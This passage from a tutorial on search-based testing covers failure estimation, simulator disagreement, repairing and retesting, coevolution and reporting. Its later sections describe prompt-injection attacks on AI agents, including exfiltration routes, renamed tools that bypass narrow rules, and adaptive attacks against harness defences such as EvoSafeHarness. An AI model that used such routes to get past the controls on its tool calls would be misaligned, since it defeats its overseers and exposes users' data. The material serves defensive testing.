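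4. Otherwise, cut the box into equal parts and repeat, until the parts reach a minimum size or the budget runs out.

The program keeps testing the labelled boxes, especially those where the model assigns a violation a higher probability, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. At the end, it estimates the share of the space that violates the requirement and bounds the volume of the wrongly labelled boxes.

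Part-X assumes that the system is deterministic and that a candidate is a list of numbers, each with a fixed range. The robustness must be bounded and vary smoothly within regions, though it can jump between them. The analysis assumes that the tester knows the right settings for the Gaussian process and that this model fits the first samples well. A failure confined to a tiny spike between tested points could break these assumptions. The proof adapts a theorem about randomly drawn samples, but Part-X chooses many of its points by Bayesian optimisation, so it is safest to treat the guarantee as no more reliable than the model.

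The bounds are fairly loose. For one box with n tests, the formula for the error rate never gives less than (2 ln n + 1)/n, which is 1.5% for 1,000 tests, while 1,000 random tests without a failure give 0.3%. But Part-X also indicates where the failures might be. It needs many evaluations when there are many dimensions. Cutting each of the ten ranges in the planning study once makes 1,024 boxes, which would take 10,240 evaluations at ten per box.

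Part-X can also analyse the results of another search without running new tests. If an evolutionary search ran all its tests in one corner of the space, most of the other boxes would have too few points to be labelled, and the tester would see which parts of the space the empty result doesn't cover.

**Bayesian safety validation** estimates the failure probability with far fewer runs of the system than plain sampling. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to pass/fail results and use it to choose the next tests. Some tests target the areas where the model is most uncertain, some the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and some the predicted failure region. They then estimate the failure probability by importance sampling on the fitted model, which takes much less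 compute to run than the system.

They applied this to a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft's camera, varying the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. The developers of an autonomous cargo aircraft use the method to supplement their evidence for certification by the Federal Aviation Administration.

The estimate depends on a model of how often each situation occurs in use. It also depends on the Gaussian process having found every important failure region, because a region it wrongly predicts to be safe adds nothing to the estimate. The program is less likely to miss a region with two variables than with 20.

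**Importance sampling with a confidence bound** keeps the final tests independent, so it avoids the problem with adaptive samples. Dietrich and colleagues first search for a region where failures seem likely. They then fix a sampling distribution that draws a share α of the tests from that region and the rest from ordinary use. Each failure gets the weight described earlier, its likelihood in ordinary use divided by its likelihood in the tests. Because some tests always come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed

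W = 1 / (1 − α).

The weighted results are no longer simple zeros and ones, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is instead at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where N is the number of tests, Z is the average weighted result and V is its variance.

If half of 10,000 tests come from the suspicious region and none fails, Z and V are zero and the bound is 0.0017 at 95% confidence. Ten thousand ordinary random tests would have given a bound of 0.0003. The method is therefore a poor choice for certifying an empty result, but it is better for measuring a failure rate once a search has found failures. In a test with simulated cruise control, Dietrich and colleagues started with a set of situations that were supposedly safe given strong brakes, then simulated weaker brakes. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank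 roughly in proportion to 1/N with importance sampling, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

The tester has to know both distributions well enough to calculate the weights, so evaluations from an evolutionary search can't count among the N final tests.

**Proof for part of a system** gives a bound that holds even against an attacker who chooses the input. Fernández Salguero suggests this for the planning model's production network, in which each sector uses other sectors' goods. In the simplest case, one sector uses up a share a of its own output and must deliver 100 units to consumers. It therefore has to produce

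100 / (1 − a).

If a is between 0.45 and 0.55, the sector needs between 182 and 222 units, because the required output always rises with a. A capacity of 230 is therefore enough for every value in that range, including those nobody tested. The proof holds only if the range is right and production follows this formula. It doesn't cover the model's firms, prices or corruption, so the search still has to test those.

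### When simulators disagree

None of these methods corrects a wrong simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three driving simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Their paper, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), compares searches that use one simulator with searches that run every candidate on two and favour candidates for which the two results agree.

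The researchers reran a selection of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time. On average, 47% of failures from single-simulator searches were valid, compared with 70% from searches with two simulators. The real gap may be smaller, because failures from single-simulator searches had to recur in ten reruns instead of five. The best pair of simulators also depended on the driving system, and for one pair the share of valid failures was 99% with one system and 25% with another.

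Those figures concern false alarms. A tester whose search found nothing needs to know about the opposite error, where a simulator passes a scenario that should fail. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running 592 scenarios in both a simplified simulator and a detailed one. The simplified simulators gave the driving software exact positions and used simple rules for motion, while the detailed ones modelled the vehicle's physics more fully.

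The two kinds of simulator agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Agreement on passes is weak evidence that a simulator can detect failures, because if 10% of scenarios fail, a simulator that passes everything will still be right 90% of the time. The paper's figures conflict on which system had which error rates, but under any interpretation the simplified simulators caught at most about a quarter of the failures seen in the detailed ones.

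A search's results can depend heavily on the simulator. In one test, a slower car cut in front of the car under test. Six searches in the simplified simulator ran 3,675 scenarios in total, and the detailed simulator confirmed no failures from them. Six searches in the detailed simulator ran 1,920 scenarios and found an average of 129 failures per search. More restarts in the simplified simulator would probably still have produced no confirmed failures.

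SimFusion reduces the problem by training a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario. The search uses the simplified simulator when the classifier is confident they will agree, and the detailed one otherwise. This method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But it still missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues used the detailed simulator to replay a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified one, 20% failed in the emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test.

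A tester should replay a random sample of the passes in the detailed simulator, because replaying only the worst candidates can miss failures that the first simulator scored as safe. If 60 randomly chosen passes also pass there, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of passes that are missed failures. If several fail, the next search should use the detailed simulator, even if the budget then allows far fewer evaluations.

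## Repairing, retesting and reporting

When a search finds an attack, the programmers know that the system fails but not why. Before looking for the cause, they should rerun the attack on fresh seeds and record how often it works, because they need that rate to judge the repair. If the repair did nothing, an attack that works in 30% of runs has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing 20 times in a row. For an attack that works in 5% of runs, the chance is 36%.

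### From an attack to its cause

Most attacks contain parts that do nothing. If a sequence of ten discount codes costs the shop £19, the loss may depend on only two of them. To find out which, the owner can drop each code in turn, place the order again, and leave that code out if the fault is still there. Going through all ten takes ten orders, and two more confirm that both remaining codes are needed. With a 1,000-word email, it is quicker to try deleting half of the text at a time, then quarters, and so on, a method programmers call delta debugging.

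The owner has to decide what counts as the fault. Most of the ten codes give ordinary discounts, which bring the price close to £60 before the faulty pair takes it lower. Some of these ordinary codes will seem necessary if the owner checks only whether the shop loses money, but none will if the owner checks whether the checkout takes off more than the codes promise.

When the system behaves randomly, each deletion needs several runs, because a shorter version that works just as well may still fail by chance.

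If part of an attack is a number, such as a speed, a tester can't delete it but can find the range in which the attack works. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) describes a simulated crash in which a car hides a pedestrian from the self-driving car behind it. When the front car drives at 3 m/s, the self-driving car detects the pedestrian too late. When the front car drives at 4 m/s, the self-driving car detects the pedestrian earlier and brakes. When the front car drives at 2 m/s, the self-driving car is moving slowly enough to stop.

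Removing irrelevant parts also makes it easier to group attacks by cause. AutoFuzz, the program in that paper, counts two violations as different if at least 10% of the scenario's settings differ, and a numerical setting differs if the gap is at least half its range. In a scenario with 26 settings, three differences are enough. Changing the weather, the colour of one car and the position of a distant pedestrian could make AutoFuzz count the same crash twice. In one test of a learned controller, it counted 575 different violations, but engineers can't tell from that count how many faults they have to repair.

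To group crashes by cause, an engineer has to look at what the software did during each run. AutoFuzz found two crashes in Baidu's Apollo software in which the car was turning left at the same kind of junction. In one, the car detected a pedestrian too late, so its perception needs to improve. In the other, it tracked an oncoming truck reliably but planned its speed badly, so its planning needs to improve.

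### Repairing the cause

The shop's programmers could make the checkout refuse the faulty pair of codes. That would stop this attack, but if the checkout adds up every pair of that type wrongly, other pairs will still work. Correcting the calculation prevents attacks with any pair of that type.

A repair can also break something else. *SafeEvolve* (2026) repairs the instructions and stored procedures around an AI agent. It changes one component at a time, so that it is clear which change caused any difference, and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It rejects the change if safety, ordinary usefulness or the quality of execution gets worse.

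A learned system may have no line of code to correct, so developers often retrain it on the attacks. Zhong and colleagues tried this with a controller that steers from camera images. For each of four driving situations, they randomly split 200 collisions found by AutoFuzz into 100 for retraining and 100 for testing. A second controller, which follows written rules and receives the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, drove the retraining scenarios. They then trained the first controller on about 2,000 images from the second controller's successful runs.

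| Situation | Successful demonstrations | Test collisions avoided after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right behind a slowing car | 64 | 82 of 100 |
| Turning left, no traffic lights | 47 | 76 of 100 |
| Crossing a junction, no traffic lights | 91 | 100 of 100 |
| Changing lane | 64 | 75 of 100 |

The controller had not trained on the test scenarios, so it did more than memorise the training scenarios. But both sets came from the same search, run against the old controller. Zhong and colleagues report no new search against the retrained controller, which might now crash in situations that the old one handled safely. They write in the abstract that retraining reduced the violations found in the new version, but their test only replayed violations found in the old one. Rerunning the old controller on the same 100 scenarios would also help separate the effect of retraining from chance,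 since it may pass some of them the second time if the simulator has any randomness.

### Why old attacks are a poor test

The first search selected attacks that exploited the old faults. After a repair, all of those attacks may be harmless even though another fault remains, such as the rounding error in the shop's checkout. A search will be guided towards that fault only if it scores candidates on the repaired checkout.

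Real attackers also change their methods. O'Reilly and colleagues (2020) trace the size of Mirai, a network of hijacked machines behind two famous attacks that flooded websites with traffic. The network shrank sharply when defenders repelled an attack, then adapted and grew again. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar result when they adapted attacks to language-model defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect against known attacks.

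Replaying old attacks is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and reveals faults that have returned. The *Agent Security Regression Harness* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, turns known abuses of AI agents into tests that developers can repeat after each change to a prompt, model or tool.

The new search should have the same budget as the old one, so the tester can compare their best-score curves. Its first population can include the old attacks, because a small mutation may get around a narrow repair. The simulated attacker should also know how the repair works, since a real attacker may find out.

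### EvoSafeHarness

A program can search for the repair as well as the attack. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, search for a harness, which is the layer of written policy and code that controls what an AI agent reads and which of its tool calls go through. The model itself stays the same. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model writes a new harness after studying the results of earlier ones.
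2. A separate reviewer, which hasn't seen the test tasks, looks for rules that an attacker could avoid by renaming a file or rewording a request. The first model then rewrites those rules.
3. The program tests the harness on a few tasks, then on more if it isn't clearly worse than no defence. The score is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeed.
4. A language model sorts the failures by the attacker's way in and the security rule broken.

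The search often replaced several narrow rules with a general one. Early harnesses had separate rules against an upload command, a copy into a hidden folder and an encoded file in a shared folder. Later harnesses let data from sensitive files go only to locations named in the task, which blocked all three and also stopped routes that had not come up in the search.

The researchers ran a separate search for each of 15 combinations of five models and three areas of work: files, finance and telecoms. The table gives average results on new tasks. A direct attack is a harmful request from the user, and an indirect attack is a harmful instruction in something the agent reads.

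| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness but also blocked much more legitimate work. EvoSafeHarness reduced usefulness by only 3.3 points on average, although the completion rate for file tasks fell from 85.3% to 76.0%, while the rate for finance tasks rose slightly. Protection also varied, and 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded when DeepSeek V4-Flash handled files. Each combination of model and task type had one search and only 35 attacks of each type, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results.

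These attacks were new to the search, but nobody had designed them to beat the finished harness. The study's most striking result, an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, has the same limitation. That test used a fixed family of attacks, and one of the three models had already resisted all of them without a defence.

Li and colleagues ran one adaptive test, on one agent model (GLM-5.2) and with one place to insert the malicious text. A language model rewrote each attack after seeing how the agent had responded. The success rate rose from 10.7% with the original attacks to 14.3% after four attempts per task and 17.9% after eight, then stayed there up to the limit of 16. The researchers conclude that the harness stays robust, but Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries, and most of their searches were still improving after 16. The three percentages match three, four and five successes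 out of 28, so the test may have included only 28 tasks. If so, the true rate after 16 attempts could be as high as 34%.

An experiment without the reviewer shows how a defence can fit too closely to the attacks used to develop it. On the tasks used in the search, harnesses built without a reviewer scored 68 on average and those built with one scored 62. On new tasks, those built without a reviewer scored 59 and those built with one scored 79. One of the unreviewed harnesses protected customers' personal data only when the agent used tools with two particular names, so a renamed tool would have bypassed the protection. The experiment ran only one search per area for each version, and such narrow rules don't explain the gap in finance, where the reviewers found none in either harness.

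### Evolving attacks and defences together

EvoSafeHarness improves the defence while the attacks stay fixed. *Testing a distributed denial of service defence mechanism using red teaming* (Rastegari, Hingston and colleagues, 2013) describes an eight-month exercise with the opposite setup. A team from Sandia National Laboratories kept changing its attacks on two network defences, but the defenders could not change anything once the exercise started. The organisers thought the results would have been much more useful if both sides could have adapted.

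Coevolution lets both sides adapt:

1. Create a population of attacks and a population of defences.
2. Run the attacks against the defences.
3. Score each attack by the damage it does and each defence by how little damage it allows.
4. Select and vary the best in each population, as in an ordinary evolutionary search.
5. Return to step 2 with the new attacks and defences.

If D(x, y) is the damage that attack x does against defence y, the defender wants the y that achieves

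min over y of max over x of D(x, y),

which is the defence whose worst attack does the least harm. The invented scores below show why averages can mislead the search.

| Patrol plan | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Plan A has the better average, but an enemy who learns of it will choose attack 3. In *Red Teaming with Coevolution*, Hingston and Preuss (2011) designed an algorithm that evolves strong strategies together with dangerous counter-strategies, so an analyst would see plan A alongside attack 3. They argue that red teaming needs its own form of coevolution because analysts want to understand each side's options. Their algorithm solved a difficult abstract problem well, and they report that it gave useful insights into a practical scenario.

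**Cycling** is one of several ways coevolution can go wrong. It happens when every strategy can be beaten by another, so none is best. Suppose one guard protects a building with two gates. If the guard stands at the north gate, attackers evolve to use the south gate. The guard moves south, the attackers return to the north gate, and the search can repeat this for thousands of generations while each side keeps beating its latest opponent. Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013) name cycling as one of the main reasons coevolution tends to produce mediocre solutions.

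**Forgetting** happens when attackers abandon a method because every defence stops it. Defences then gain nothing from keeping that protection, and mutation may remove it. If it does, the old attack works again, but no attacker in the current population uses it.

One side can also become much stronger than the other. If every defence stops every attack, all the attacks score zero, and the scores can't guide the search towards better ones.

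The usual remedy is to keep past opponents in an archive and test new candidates against them too. At the building, a guard who always stands at the same gate would then fail against half of the archive. If the search allows random choices, it can find a guard who picks a gate at random and stops half of the attacks whichever gate the attackers use. Weaker defences in the archive also help attackers that have fallen behind, because these attackers can score differently from one another again. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* that AlphaStar, a program that learned a real-time strategy game, trained against its own past versions to prevent forgetting. It also faced opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses.

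Running 50 attacks against 50 defences takes 2,500 evaluations per generation, and testing each side against an archive of 20 past opponents adds another 2,000. The archive also doesn't push the search towards new kinds of attack. Zong and colleagues describe a method that disables attacks already found, so the search has to look for other kinds.

A coevolved defence still needs to be tested with a different search algorithm, because it has adapted to the attackers that one algorithm produced, just as GPT-5.6 had adapted to GPT-Red.

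### What to report

To judge a result, a reader needs to know how much effort went into the search and what it could have found. The table gives a template, filled in for an invented search of the shop's repaired checkout.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack space | Every ordered choice of ten from the 40 current codes, about 3 × 10¹⁵, on one basket that cost the shop £60 |
| Attacker's knowledge | All the codes and the final price, but not the program; no limit on orders |
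| Damage score | £60 minus the price charged; above zero is a failure |
| Algorithm | Genetic algorithm with 100 candidates, tournaments of two, and the old attacks in the first population; code and seeds saved |
| Budget | 20,000 orders per run |
| Number of runs | Ten; the lowest price was £63 in seven runs and £64 in three |
| Random baseline | 200,000 orders drawn uniformly; no failures, lowest price £68 |
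| Best-score curve | Flat after about 8,000 orders in every run |
| Validation | The £63 order cost the same on a copy of the live site; the search found eight of ten planted faults |
| Not searched | Other baskets, changes to the basket during checkout, two browser windows, future codes |

A sound conclusion would read, "Ten searches of 20,000 orders each found no sequence of ten current codes that makes the repaired checkout sell this basket below cost. The lowest price found was £63. The searches missed two of ten planted faults and did not cover other baskets or changes during checkout."

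It would be unsound to write, "After 400,000 attacks without a loss, customers cannot use discount codes to buy below cost." The 400,000 includes both evolved and random orders, but only the random ones support a statistical bound. Even that bound allows about 46 billion losing sequences. The claim also covers the whole shop, although the result is for one basket.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) covers much more than a search, in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, which the template's saved seeds, damage score and validation would help provide. The template has no entry for persistence, such as whether an attack survives in an agent's memory after the conversation ends, so anyone testing AI agents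 should add one.

NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. The draft paired each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and reused successful attacks as regression tests. Its measures included attack success rate, recall (the share of real cases that a detector catches), false-positive rate and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds). None of these shows whether random sampling would have done as well. Reports should also state the search budget used to reach each success rate.
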